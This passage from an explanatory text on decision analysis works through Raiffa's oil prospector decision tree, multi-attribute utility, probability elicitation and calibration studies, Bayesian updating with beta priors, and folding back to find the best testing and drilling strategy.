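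With this formula, adding the same sum to every amount in a gamble raises the certainty equivalent by exactly that sum. This makes it simple to allow for the cost of a test, but it also has the slightly odd result that a prospector who strikes oil and becomes rich will be just as cautious about the next plot. Anyone whose wealth changes a lot should answer the questions again.

The executives' bids show that a person's attitude to small gambles can be a poor guide to their attitude to large ones. If the formula holds, a certainty equivalent of $60 for the $200 toss implies a risk tolerance of about $111. Someone with that risk tolerance would turn down even odds of winning $200 or losing $100, and could hardly run a company that way. When top managers answer questions about the company's money, their risk tolerances are far larger. McNamee and Celona report answers from three large oil and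 chemical companies in the 1970s. The smallest, with equity of $1 billion, had a risk tolerance of $150 million, and the largest, with equity of $12 billion, had one of $2 billion. Their rule of thumb is about a sixth of equity. By that rule, a risk tolerance of $100,000 would suit a firm with equity of about $600,000, though a rule based on very large companies may not fit a wildcatter.

It is debatable whether a large company should be cautious at all. Its shareholders usually own pieces of many companies, so one firm's dry hole is likely to be offset by another's strike. Under standard finance theory, managers should therefore go by expected value and allow only for risks that affect the whole market. McNamee and Celona answer that employees, suppliers and distributors can't spread their risks like this and may want extra pay for taking part in a risky project, a cost that project analyses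 usually leave out. The case for caution is clearer for the small prospector, because all the owner's money is in one firm.

### Several objectives at once

Money is the only objective in the oil problem, but Raiffa's choice between Columbia and Harvard could not be reduced to money so easily. He and his wife Estelle scored the two offers on ten objectives. Columbia was better on some and Harvard on others, so they had to decide how much each objective mattered. Estelle was not mathematically inclined, but she joined in all the assessments, and Raiffa told Fienberg that they agreed on practically everything.

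An invented choice between two jobs shows how such a calculation works. Each job gets a score from 0 to 1 on each objective, with 0 for the worst level in the comparison and 1 for the best, and each objective gets a weight:

| Objective | Weight | Job A | Score | Job B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.40 | $100,000 | 1 | $80,000 | 0 |
| Travel to work each week | 0.35 | 10 hours | 0 | 2 hours | 1 |
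| Colleagues | 0.25 | Fair | 0.5 | Very good | 0.9 |

Job A's total is 0.40 + 0 + 0.125 = 0.525. Job B's is 0 + 0.35 + 0.225 = 0.575, so B is slightly better. Raiffa later called his own analysis "primitive", and adding weighted scores does rely on substantial assumptions.

Raiffa began to work on a proper theory after spending the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American government. His task was to criticise the methods in its reports, and he found that they often neglected competing objectives and that "the hard drove out the soft". By 1967 he was circulating drafts of *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*, which RAND published as a memorandum (Raiffa, 1969). It describes each option by a sequence of numbers, one for each attribute, where an attribute measures how well the option does on one objective. It also shows how to build the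 list of attributes by arranging them in a hierarchy, with examples from transport in the north-eastern United States and from medical treatment.

Uncertainty makes the problem much harder. Suppose the person choosing a job needs a utility for every combination of salary and travelling time. Questions about gambles on salary make sense only if the travelling time is fixed, say at 2 hours. The answers give a curve for jobs with 2 hours of travel, but that curve may not apply to jobs with 5 or 10 hours. Without some further assumption, the person would have to answer a new set of questions for every possible travelling time. The economist Alvin Klevorick objected in 1969 that the recipe for two attributes in Raiffa's 1968 book was not workable, and later theory had to solve the problem of where to fix the other attribute.

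The solution rests on two conditions that the person can check by answering questions:

- **Preferential independence:** how the person would trade two attributes against each other does not depend on the levels of the rest.
- **Utility independence:** how the person would choose among gambles on one attribute does not depend on the levels of the rest.

Job-hunters can easily break the first condition, because how much salary someone would give up for an office closer to home depends on how many days a week they must go there. It helps to replace distance and days with a single attribute, hours of travel each week. The second condition fails for someone who would gamble on a bonus only if the job came with a secure pension. This person always prefers more salary to less, so the pension doesn't change their ranking of sure salaries, but it does change their attitude to gambles.

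Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, a paper from the thesis that Raiffa supervised, showed how much utility independence achieves. Call the attributes x and y, and give a utility of 0 to a starting combination x₀, y₀. If attitudes to gambles on x are the same at every level of y, then the utility curves for x at different levels of y can differ only in their zero point and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. So

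u(x, y) = u(x₀, y) + f(y) × u(x, y₀)

for some positive f(y). If y is utility independent of x as well, the same reasoning gives

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + h(x) × u(x₀, y).

Both expressions stand for the same number, and rearranging them gives

(f(y) − 1) / u(x₀, y) = (h(x) − 1) / u(x, y₀).

The left side depends only on y and the right side only on x, so both must equal a constant, k. Putting k back into the first expression gives the result:

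u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y) + k × u(x, y₀) × u(x₀, y)

The person now has to answer questions about gambles on salary at just one travelling time, and gambles on travelling time at just one salary. The utilities of two further combinations put the two curves on the same scale and fix k. It no longer matters which travelling time and salary are held fixed. This answers Klevorick, but only for people who meet the condition or can find attributes for which they do.

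Keeney and Raiffa's book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) covers any number of attributes. If every pair of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest, and at least one attribute is utility independent of the rest, there are only two possible formulas for overall utility. Each attribute has a utility uᵢ, from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and a weight kᵢ between 0 and 1.

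- Additive: u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ
- Multiplicative: 1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ)

The additive formula applies if the weights add up to 1. Otherwise the multiplicative formula applies, with k chosen so that u equals 1 when every attribute is at its best.

With two attributes, a person's preference between two gambles shows which formula to use. One gamble gives an even chance of a high salary with a good pension or a low salary with a bad pension. The other gives an even chance of a high salary with a bad pension or a low salary with a good one. A person who finds the gambles equally good can add up weighted utilities. Someone who prefers the second, because it always brings at least one good thing, has weights that sum to more than 1 and a negative k.

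### The formulas at work: sites for a power station

Ralph Keeney and Keshavan Nair went through all these steps for a group of public utilities in Washington State that needed a site for a nuclear power station. Their study appears in the volume by Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977), *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*. Nine candidate sites remained, and the team compared them on six attributes:

| Attribute | Worst level | Weight |
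|---|---|---|
| Extra cost a year | $40 million | 0.400 |
| People living nearby | Like 200 per square mile | 0.358 |
| Salmon lost | All of 100,000 | 0.218 |
| Disruption to local communities | Top of a descriptive scale | 0.104 |
| Power line through sensitive land | 50 miles | 0.059 |
| Other harm to wildlife at the site | Top of a descriptive scale | 0.013 |

To test preferential independence, the team asked itself what yearly cost, with all the salmon lost, would be as bad as a cost of $40 million with none lost. The answer was $20 million whether the other four attributes were at their best or worst levels. To assess utilities, an experienced biologist considered harm in the middle of the wildlife scale, such as the loss of a square mile of half-farmed, half-wooded land. The biologist judged this as good as a gamble with a 0.6 chance of no harm and a 0.4 chance of the worst harm on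 the scale, so its utility was 0.6. The oil problem used the same procedure, with money in place of wildlife harm.

The largest weight, 0.4 for cost, came from a similar question. The team judged a site with no extra cost and everything else at its worst to be as good as a gamble with a 0.4 chance of everything at its best and a 0.6 chance of everything at its worst. They worked out the other weights from trade-offs against cost. For example, they would accept an increase in cost from $5 million to $40 million a year to move the plant from the most populated kind of site to an uninhabited one. The six weights add up to about 1.15, so the team needed the multiplicative formula, with k at −0.325.

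All these numbers are the consultants' judgments, not those of the people who would live near the plant. The consultants acted as the decision maker on behalf of the utilities, then changed the inputs to try out other points of view.

### How mistakes show

The easiest mistake to catch is an answer that changes with the wording of the question. Raiffa and Schlaifer found that people gave different utilities for gains and losses than for total assets. The prospector with $140,000 might refuse a gamble to "win $50,000 or lose $70,000" but accept the same gamble described as "end up with $190,000 or $70,000". Raiffa and Schlaifer chose to ask about total assets, because asking about gains and losses made people attach too much importance to the zero point. In the volume by Bell and colleagues, the psychologist Amos Tversky describes a related bias, in which people give extra value to an outcome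 when it is certain. Utilities are found by asking people to compare a sure thing with a gamble, so the answers are likely to exaggerate their caution. In his memoir, Raiffa advised asking in both ways, warning people that their answers will conflict, and using the conflict to make them think harder. Keeney and Nair likewise checked their weights with trade-offs that left cost out.

Weights can mislead when people set them without looking at the range of outcomes. Suppose Job B raises its salary offer from $80,000 to $95,000. That is still the lower of the two salaries, so it still scores 0, and the old weights still give totals of 0.525 for Job A and 0.575 for Job B. The weight on salary has to fall because it now covers a difference of $5,000 instead of $20,000. If each dollar matters equally, it should fall to 0.10, which lowers Job A's total to 0.225. Raiffa faced an extreme case when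 Harvard offered to double his Columbia salary and Columbia agreed to match the offer. Salary could then no longer favor either university, however much he cared about money.

The power-station weights depend on the range each scale covers. Harm to wildlife gets 0.013, about a thirtieth of the weight on cost, because the worst level on its scale is roughly the loss of one square mile of virgin forest, wetland or habitat of endangered species, and the team judged that avoiding it was worth about $1 million a year. Someone who writes down 0.13 because they think "wildlife is a third as important as money" is weighing wildlife in general rather than the loss of this square mile. Keeney and Nair note that if the highest extra cost had been below $40 million, some other attribute might have ranked first.

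Counting an objective twice is harder to notice, because each item on the list looks reasonable. If the job-hunter adds "money left over each month" with another weight of 0.40, Job A jumps to 0.925 and easily beats Job B, though neither job has changed. Bell and colleagues therefore ask for attributes that don't overlap. A case in their volume shows how the problem can arise. Two consultants, Arnoldo Hax and Karl Wiig, helped a company decide how to bid for two parcels of land with mineral deposits. One strategy was best on money alone, but another was best when the amount of crude oil the company would acquire was added as a second objective. The company's decision maker followed the second strategy. In the discussion, Richard Meyer, playing devil's advocate, suggested that they had added the second objective "to make the calculation come out with the desired answer". The profit figures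 already include what the oil will sell for, so the extra objective is legitimate only if the company wants the oil for some other reason, such as keeping its refineries supplied when oil is scarce.

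## Putting probabilities on the events

The prospector's tree has five chance nodes. One stands for the result of the seismic test. The other four stand for what drilling reveals, one if there is no test and one for each of the three test results. Every branch at these nodes needs a probability, which the prospector can work out from two sets of judgments: how likely the plot is to be dry, wet or soaking before any test, and how often a crew reports each kind of structure on each kind of plot.

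### Turning a belief into a number

A geologist may have a definite feeling about a plot without having a number in mind. An analyst can find the number by offering bets:

1. Let the geologist choose between two tickets. One pays $1,000 if the plot turns out to be dry. The other pays $1,000 if the geologist draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 20 of them red.
2. If the geologist prefers the ticket on the plot, their probability for "dry" is above 0.2. Ask again with 80 red balls. If they now prefer the bag, it is below 0.8.
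3. Keep narrowing the range until the geologist finds the tickets equally good. If that happens at 50 red balls, the probability is 0.5.

Many analysts use a wheel with a coloured sector instead of a bag, because they can quickly resize the sector.

Both tickets must pay the same prize. If p is the geologist's probability for a dry plot and q is the chance of a red ball, the tickets are equally good when

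p × u(prize) + (1 − p) × u(nothing) = q × u(prize) + (1 − q) × u(nothing),

and this holds only when p = q. So it doesn't matter how cautious the geologist is or how much they value $1,000.

The argument fails if the person already stands to gain or lose money depending on the event. Suppose a prospector with a risk tolerance of $100,000 has decided to drill and believes the chances of dry, wet and soaking are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An extra $1,000 is worth about 2.01 times as much to this prospector after a dry hole as at break-even, 0.61 times as much after a wet one and 0.14 times as much after a soaking one. The ticket on "dry" pays only after a dry hole, when extra money is worth most, so its value is proportional to 0.5 × 2.01, or about 1.01. A ticket on the bag has the same chance q of paying whatever is in the ground, so its value is proportional to q × (0.5 × 2.01 + 0.3 × 0.61 + 0.2 ×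 0.14), or about 1.22q. The prospector will find the tickets equally good at about 83 red balls, and an analyst who accepted that answer would record 0.83 instead of 0.5. It is safer to ask a geologist who has no share in the well.

In *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978) found that an interview was the most effective way to get probabilities from an expert. Before asking for any numbers, the interviewer motivates the expert, defines the quantity and gets the expert to weigh general knowledge against the details of the case. The definition is clear enough if a clairvoyant could give the answer without asking for clarification. "Will the plot be wet?" fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask how many barrels count as wet. The decision maker can accept the expert's numbers or change them based on their own judgment.

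### Asking about quantities

Some events are amounts, such as the number of barrels a successful well will produce. There are too many possible amounts to bet on each one, so the analyst asks for a few landmarks:

- **Median:** "What number is the yield as likely to be above as below?" Suppose the geologist answers 100,000 barrels.
- **Quartiles:** "If you learned that the yield was below 100,000, what number would split that range into two equally likely parts?" The answer, say 60,000, is the lower quartile. The matching question about yields above 100,000 gives the upper quartile, say 170,000.
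- **Extremes:** "What number is so low that there is only one chance in 100 of a smaller yield?" The geologist might say 20,000, and 500,000 for the matching question at the top.

The yield should fall between the quartiles half the time and outside the extremes 2% of the time. Alpert and Raiffa (2013), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which dates from 1969, call this method direct fractile assessment and often used it in practice. A fractile is the value with a given probability of lying above the true amount, so the lower quartile is the 0.25 fractile. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Alpert-Raiffa Experiment*, a classroom version of their test, gives students the median salary of a Boston Red Sox player in 1998, $1,000,000, and asks for their 0.25 and 0.75 fractiles for 2008.

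The analyst then draws a smooth curve through the points. Two or three judgments can be enough. In an example from Raiffa and Schlaifer, a manager's best estimate of demand is 2,500, and the manager would bet even money that it lies between 2,000 and 3,000. A bell-shaped Normal curve with a standard deviation of about 740 fits both judgments, and the manager may feel that further refinement isn't worth the trouble.

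Landmarks are easy to test by asking about bets. If the quartiles are 60,000 and 170,000, the geologist should be equally happy to bet that the yield will fall between them or outside them. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologist Pitz asked six people for two values that would divide the possible range of a quantity into three equally likely parts. When they chose among bets on those parts a few days later, they strongly preferred the middle one, which was inconsistent with their judgment that all three were equally likely.

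Raiffa and his colleagues expected such contradictions from their experts, many of whom came from DuPont and Ford. As with the questions about utilities, they asked both ways and had the experts reconsider when the answers didn't match.

### Revising the probabilities after a test

Suppose the geologist's answers for this plot are as follows. The last three columns give the chance that the crew reports each result if the plot is of that kind:

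| Plot | Prior probability | No structure | Open structure | Closed structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Wet | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Soaking | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Out of 1,000 plots like this one, about 500 would be dry, and the crew would find no structure on 0.6 of these, or 300. It would also find none on 90 of the 300 wet plots and 20 of the 200 soaking ones. That makes 410 plots with no structure, so the probability of this result is 0.41. Of those, 300 are dry, so the probability that a plot with no structure is dry is 300/410, or 0.732.

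This is Bayes' theorem. Multiply each prior by the chance of the result on that kind of plot, add up the products, and divide each product by the total:

| Result | Dry | Wet | Soaking | Total (probability of the result) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Open structure | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Closed structure | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the posterior probabilities:

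| Result | Dry | Wet | Soaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | 0.732 | 0.220 | 0.049 |
| Open structure | 0.429 | 0.343 | 0.229 |
| Closed structure | 0.208 | 0.375 | 0.417 |

The tree now has all its probabilities. The totals go on the branches for the test results, the posteriors on the drilling branches that follow each result, and the priors on the drilling branches where the prospector skips the test.

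An open structure changes the probabilities only a little, because it is fairly common on every kind of plot. A closed structure doubles the probability of a soaking plot, but the chance of a dry hole is still about one in five.

People easily confuse the chance of a result given the state with the chance of the state given the result. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's problem about the electronic component, the maker gives the component a 0.3 chance of needing adjustment. The test gives an unfavourable result for 80% of the components that need adjusting and for 30% of those that don't. After an unfavourable result, the probability that the component needs adjusting is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.21), or about 0.53. Many people would put it near 0.8, but it is lower because most components were fine to begin with.

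People who revise probabilities by intuition sometimes change them too little and sometimes too much. In one common experiment, people are told that one bag holds mostly red chips and another mostly blue. They see a few chips drawn from one bag and judge which bag it is. If the bags are 70% and 30% red and a sample of 12 chips contains 8 red ones, the probability that it came from the mostly red bag is 0.97. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, report that people's revisions in such tasks are usually too small. When the evidence is itself uncertain, people tend to revise too much, because they treat their best guess about the evidence as fact. A prospector who reads "closed structure" as "soaking" makes this mistake. Judging the inputs separately and then calculating the result avoids both errors, though it can't correct bad inputs.

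The calculation can also start from the other end. Raiffa and Schlaifer pointed out that a geologist may know more about the last two tables than about the first. Old drilling records show how much oil people found under each type of structure, and a geologist can often say how common each type is. If so, the geologist can fill in the posteriors and the totals directly, and nobody needs Bayes' theorem to solve the tree. The prior follows from them, since

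0.41 × 0.732 + 0.35 × 0.429 + 0.24 × 0.208 = 0.5

for a dry plot.

The two routes also let the prospector check the geologist's estimates for consistency. If the geologist accepts every number in the first table but, when asked directly, says that only a quarter of plots like this show no structure, the estimates conflict, because the table implies 41%. The geologist may have been too pessimistic about the plot, or may have overestimated how often a dry plot shows no structure. The arithmetic doesn't show which, but it helps the geologist see which judgments to reconsider.

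### When updating is just addition

A table is enough when the ground can be in only three states. It becomes clumsy when the unknown could take any value in a range, such as the share of plots in a new district that hold oil. For these cases, Raiffa and Schlaifer proposed choosing the prior from a family of curves. They wanted a family that made updating easy, was varied enough to match what people actually believe, and had parameters that meant something to the user.

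For an unknown share *p*, the beta distributions meet these requirements well. The height of the curve beta(a, b) at *p* is proportional to *p*^(a−1) × (1 − *p*)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). Suppose a prospector's belief about the district is beta(2, 8), with a mean of 0.20. Other companies then drill ten wells there, and three strike oil. If the wells are independent of one another once the share is known, the probability of three particular successes and seven failures is *p*³(1 − *p*)⁷. Multiplying the prior by this gives

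*p*(1 − *p*)⁷ × *p*³(1 − *p*)⁷ = *p*⁴(1 − *p*)¹⁴,

which is the curve for beta(5, 15). The prospector has simply added the three successes to the 2 and the seven failures to the 8. The mean rises to 5/20, or 0.25. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when, as here, the posterior always belongs to the same family.

The prior works like a record of ten earlier wells, two of them successful. A prospector with a beta(20, 80) prior also expects 20% of plots to hold oil, but as firmly as if they had seen 100 wells. The same ten new wells move this prospector's mean only to 23/110, or 0.21. A best guess of 0.20 alone is therefore not enough to work out how new evidence should change it.

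An analyst can ask people directly how many imaginary observations their belief is worth. Schaefer and Borcherding tried this in 1973 with 22 university students, who judged 18 unknown proportions in each of four sessions. The students found the question very hard. On the first day, their middle ranges, which should have contained half of the true values, contained only 16%. By the fourth day, after detailed feedback, they contained 48%.

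The beta family also limits which opinions a person can express. A geologist might think that a district is either almost barren or very rich, which calls for a curve with one peak near 0.05 and another near 0.6. No beta curve has that shape, though a weighted mixture of two does. Using a single beta prior because it makes the calculation easy would misrepresent the geologist's opinion.

### How good the numbers are

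Raiffa reports that the experts' middle ranges were too narrow, with about a third of the true values falling between their quartiles instead of half. His memoir gives no data for this, and he and Marc Alpert found the same share among students, so he may have been thinking partly of the students.

Alpert and Raiffa's participants were taking courses at Harvard Business School and knew the basics of decision analysis. Each person gave the median, the quartiles and two extremes for ten uncertain quantities. In the first experiment, the researchers tried four ways of asking for the extremes, and people did badly with all of them. When the researchers asked for extremes with one chance in 100 that the true value lay beyond each, 46% of the true values fell outside the range. The figure was 40% when they asked for one chance in 1,000, and 47% when they asked for the lowest and highest possible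 values.

Three more groups judged ten quantities, received a long report on how they had done, and heard an appeal to spread their extremes further apart. They then judged ten new quantities:

| Participants | Stage | True values between the quartiles (ideal 50%) | True values outside the extremes (ideal 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two business school groups | Before feedback | 33% | 39% |
| | After feedback | 44% | 23% |
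| Group from other departments | Before feedback | 36% | 21% |
| | After feedback | 43% | 9% |

The feedback seems to have helped, although even the best group was surprised more than four times as often as it should have been. The second set of questions may also have been easier, which would explain some of the gain. The subject mattered too. For two quantities about the students themselves, such as how many of them preferred Scotch to bourbon, 58% of the true values fell between the quartiles.

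One explanation is that people start from their best guess and don't move far enough away from it, which psychologists call anchoring. If so, it may help to name a value and ask how likely the quantity is to exceed it. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards tested this in 1975 with groups of seven to nine students. One group gave fractiles, and 34% of the true values fell outside the most extreme ones. Another answered questions such as how likely it was that Canada's population exceeded 25 million, and only 5% fell outside the extremes. But weather forecasters in experiments by Murphy and Winkler did better when they chose the range themselves than when they gave a probability for a fixed range. Asking both ways is sensible, since nobody knows in advance which will suit a particular geologist.

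People also seem to anchor on a best guess even when they have good data. In 1973 Brown gave 31 people extensive historical records with each of 14 questions. For example, they saw quarterly consumer prices from 1962 to mid-1970 and had to forecast the level at the end of 1970. The true value fell outside their extremes 42% of the time. For 11 of the questions, they would have had no misses if they had used the lowest and highest figures in the record as their extremes.

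Some experts do much better. Between April 1967 and March 1968, the US Weather Bureau collected tens of thousands of rain forecasts. For the period just ahead, the chances its forecasters stated differed from how often it actually rained by only about 3 percentage points on average. This agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration. Staël von Holstein studied another group of forecasters in 1971 and found them badly overconfident about temperatures up to five days ahead and total rainfall over five days.

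A forecaster who gives the chance of rain every day finds out the next day whether it rained. A prospector, who drills far fewer wells, each one different, has less feedback to learn from. Slovic and colleagues add that many decisions turn out much the same even when the estimates behind them are poor, so the person never notices the error. After an event happens, people also remember giving it a higher probability than they did. Writing the numbers down before drilling provides a record to check against. Even regular feedback doesn't guarantee improvement. An expert who predicted attendance at 175 film showings, and learned the result each time, improved only in the first few days.

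Training can also improve forecasts of political events, which, like oil wells, differ from one another. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a lesson of less than an hour in four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. The lesson improved accuracy by 6 to 11% compared with a control group, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. That modest gain is worth an hour's training, but the training is unlikely to turn a poor judge into a good one.

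A person could instead correct the ranges afterwards. The statistician Andrew Gelman suggests a rule for this, described in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). Telling people to widen their ranges is awkward, because those who know about overconfidence may already have done so. Under Gelman's rule, people write down a guess and reasonable bounds without trying to correct them, then widen the bounds by a fixed factor. If uncorrected ranges contain the true value a third of the time, then on a Normal curve they extend about 0.43 standard deviations either side of the middle, and they would need to extend 0.67 to contain it half the time. The ratio is about 1.56, which he rounds to 1.5. For amounts that can't be negative, he applies the factor on a logarithmic scale. The geologist's range of 60,000 to 170,000 barrels would become roughly 46,000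 to 221,000.

Gelman tried this on a football player's career passing yardage, and his first range already contained the true figure, but one example can't show much. The psychologist Jon Baron told him that the problem was psychological and that no mathematical fix would work consistently, though some changes to how people make the judgment might help a lot. An experiment by Hession and McCarthy supports Baron's doubts about easy remedies. They urged 37 graduate students to make sure their middle ranges held half the probability. Most of those who changed their ranges made them narrower, and only 25% of the true values fell inside.

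An analyst who corrects an expert's probability for one event must also change the others so that the total is still 1. If the analyst thinks the geologist overestimates the chance of a dry plot and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4, the probabilities of the other two kinds of plot must rise by a total of 0.1. Savage pointed out in 1971 that an expert who suspects the analyst of adjusting the answers may adjust them in advance, and then neither knows what the other's numbers mean.

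### Is it worth building on such numbers?

Raiffa's critics complained that it was wrong to build a logical structure on such imperfect judgments. He gave Savage's answer, that shifting sands are a better foundation than a void, meaning that it is better to base a decision on imperfect judgments than on no judgment at all.

Savage was right that refusing to state a probability doesn't remove it from the choice. In the shopkeeper's problem, the two orders are equally good when the probability of high demand is 0.6, so someone who orders 20 items without stating a probability acts as if it were higher than that. The probability doesn't need to be very accurate, because any value below 0.6 leads to the same order. If the shopkeeper says 0.55 when the evidence supports 0.65, the mistake loses an average of only $5, the difference between $45 and $40. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards showed in 1973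 that even fairly large errors often reduce the expected payoff only slightly.

Errors can still be large enough to matter. If the shopkeeper says 0.7 when the evidence supports 0.2, the shopkeeper will choose the larger order, which has an expected value of $0, over the smaller one, which has an expected value of $40. Overconfidence does the most damage when a decision depends on rare disasters, because people judge extremes worst. The American government's reactor safety study of the 1970s gave upper and lower limits for failure rates at each level of its analysis, with a 5% chance of a value beyond either limit. If experts set such limits too narrowly at every level, the errors compound and the final figure looks far more certain than it is.

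The word "void" is the weaker part of Savage's reply, because there is often a record to build on. Brown's participants had one, and they did worse than the record alone because they trusted their own opinions too much. Judgment is necessary for a question with no useful history, such as how a new product will sell. For the oil plot, it is sounder to start from the share of similar plots nearby that turned out to be dry, and the geologist should depart from that share only for a reason they can state.

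## Working out the best plan and whether to learn more first

The prospector's tree now has an amount at every end point and a probability on every chance branch. The rest is arithmetic, which the prospector does from right to left, settling the last choices first. This order is necessary because the prospector cannot tell whether the seismic test is worth its price without knowing what to do after each result, and that depends on what drilling would then be worth.

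### Folding back

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the value of each consequence at its end point.
2. Find a chance node whose branches all end in values. Multiply each value by its probability, add up the products and write the total beside the node.
3. Find a decision node whose branches all end in values. Write the largest value beside the node and cross out the other branches.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the first node has a value. The branches that remain are the best plan.

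Raiffa and Schlaifer called this "averaging out and folding back". In their format of 1961, with its four moves, it comes down to three operations and a final choice. For each test result and each act, average over the states of the world. For each test result, take the best act. For each experiment, average over the test results. Then pick the best experiment. In symbols, the value of the whole problem is

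u* = max over e of E over z of max over a of E over θ of u(e, z, a, θ),

where e is the experiment, z its result, a the act, θ the state of the world, u the value of the consequence and E an average. The formula has to be worked from the inside out, starting with the average over θ.

In the oil problem, with all amounts in thousands of dollars, drilling without a test is worth

0.5 × (−70) + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 20.

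For the other three drilling nodes, the prospector uses the posterior probabilities. Of 410 plots with no structure, 300 are dry, 90 wet and 20 soaking, so drilling on such a plot is worth (300 × (−70) + 90 × 50 + 20 × 200)/410, or −30.5. The same sum for the other results gives:

| Test result | Probability | Drill | Don't drill | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | 0.41 | −30.5 | 0 | Don't drill |
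| Open structure | 0.35 | 32.9 | 0 | Drill |
| Closed structure | 0.24 | 87.5 | 0 | Drill |

Averaging the value of the better choice over the three test results gives 0.41 × 0 + 0.35 × 32.9 + 0.24 × 87.5 = 32.5. The test costs 10, so testing is worth 22.5, against 20 for drilling without it and 0 for walking away. The best plan is to pay for the test and drill unless the crew finds no structure. *Making Decisions with Belief Functions* (2013) uses the same problem as an introductory example and gives the same plan and the same $22,500.

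Subtracting the 10 from the average at the end gives the same answer as subtracting it from every end point after the test.

These are the amounts the best plan can lead to, with drilling untested for comparison:

| Plan | Possible amounts and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| Test, then drill on open or closed structure | −80 (0.20), −10 (0.41), 40 (0.21), 190 (0.18) |
| Drill untested | −70 (0.50), 50 (0.30), 200 (0.20) |

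The better plan loses money 61% of the time, compared with 50% for the worse one. Most of its losses are only the price of a discouraging test, and the chance of a dry hole falls from one in two to one in five. The plan also passes up some oil, because 11 plots in 100 show no structure but are wet or soaking. A prospector who follows the plan and hits a dry hole has had bad luck but hasn't necessarily chosen badly. McNamee and Celona call this distinction between good decisions and good outcomes one of the two basic insights of the field, and complain that companies that ignore it look for someone to blame.

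### Comparing complete strategies

The prospector could reach the same answer without folding anything back. A strategy states whether to test and what to do after each result. There are two strategies without the test. With it, there are two choices after each of three results, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 more. The next table gives the average result of all ten on each kind of plot, after the cost of any test:

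| Strategy | Dry | Wet | Soaking | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk away untested | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drill untested | −70 | 50 | 200 | 20 |
| Test, never drill | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Test, drill on closed only | −17 | 5 | 90 | 11 |
| Test, drill on open only | −31 | 10 | 70 | 1.5 |
| **Test, drill on open or closed** | −38 | 25 | 170 | **22.5** |
| Test, drill on none only | −52 | 5 | 10 | −22.5 |
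| Test, drill on none or open | −73 | 25 | 90 | −11 |
| Test, drill on none or closed | −59 | 20 | 110 | −1.5 |
| Test, always drill | −80 | 40 | 190 | 10 |

The best strategy leads to drilling on 40% of dry plots, because the crew reports an open or closed structure on that share of them. Its average result on a dry plot is therefore 0.4 × (−70) − 10 = −38. The last column is the average of the three middle columns, weighted by the priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This calculation doesn't use the posterior probabilities, so it doesn't need Bayes' theorem.

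Wald's theory would use only the three middle columns. These aren't enough to choose between drilling untested and the winning strategy, because the winning strategy does better only on dry plots. Choosing between them requires the priors used to calculate the last column.

Raiffa and Schlaifer proved that the two methods always agree. A strategy's expected value is the sum, over all test results, of the probability of each result times the average value of the act the strategy prescribes after it. Changing the act after one result changes only that result's term, so the best strategy uses the best act after every result. Folding back finds those same acts. Both methods therefore give each experiment the same value and lead to the same choice of experiment.

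The proof assumes that the prospector can choose separately after each result. Suppose a bank will lend the money for drilling only if the whole plan has at most a 10% chance of ending in a dry hole. The best plan overall has a 20% chance, so the bank would refuse it. Testing and drilling only on a closed structure has a 5% chance and is worth 11, which makes it the best plan the bank will accept. Folding back would miss this plan, because the choices allowed at one node depend on how much of the 10% the other nodes use. Even without such a rule, choosing separately after each result relies on the sure-thing principle that convinced Raiffa.

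Folding back usually takes much less work than comparing whole strategies. If the crew has already reported a closed structure, the prospector needs to look only at that one node, whereas a strategy covers results that never happened. The number of strategies also grows very fast. A prospector who runs two different tests with three possible results each may see nine pairs of results, and there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to respond to them. For this reason, the oil problem is now used to test computer methods. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026) uses versions with several tests and randomly generated probabilities and payoffs to compare how fast different formulations find the best strategy.

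### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

The list of strategies is a good check on a folded tree, because the most common mistakes all produce a value for the test that doesn't match the list.

- **Averaging at a decision node.** A beginner may treat "drill" and "don't drill" as equally likely and write the average beside the node. If the prospector does this after all three results, the branch for testing comes to 0.5 × 20 − 10 = 0. The prospector will not toss a coin after seeing a closed structure, so the node is worth the better of its two branches.
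- **Using the priors after the test.** If the prospector leaves 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the drilling branches after every result, drilling is worth 20 each time, whatever the crew reports. The branch for testing is then worth 20 − 10 = 10, and the test looks like a waste of exactly its own cost.
- **Counting the cost twice.** Someone who has taken 10 from each end point may take it off again when comparing the first two branches. The test plan then falls to 12.5, and drilling untested looks better.

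The opposite mistake is to subtract the 10 wherever the prospector drills after the test but leave "don't drill" at 0, which gives the test plan a value of 26.6. The prospector pays for the test whether or not they drill, so the cost belongs on both branches.

### Allowing for risk

A prospector for whom a dry hole would be a serious loss replaces each amount with its utility, folds back in the same way, and turns the final average back into a certainty equivalent. With the exponential formula for utility and a risk tolerance of R, the certainty equivalent of a gamble is

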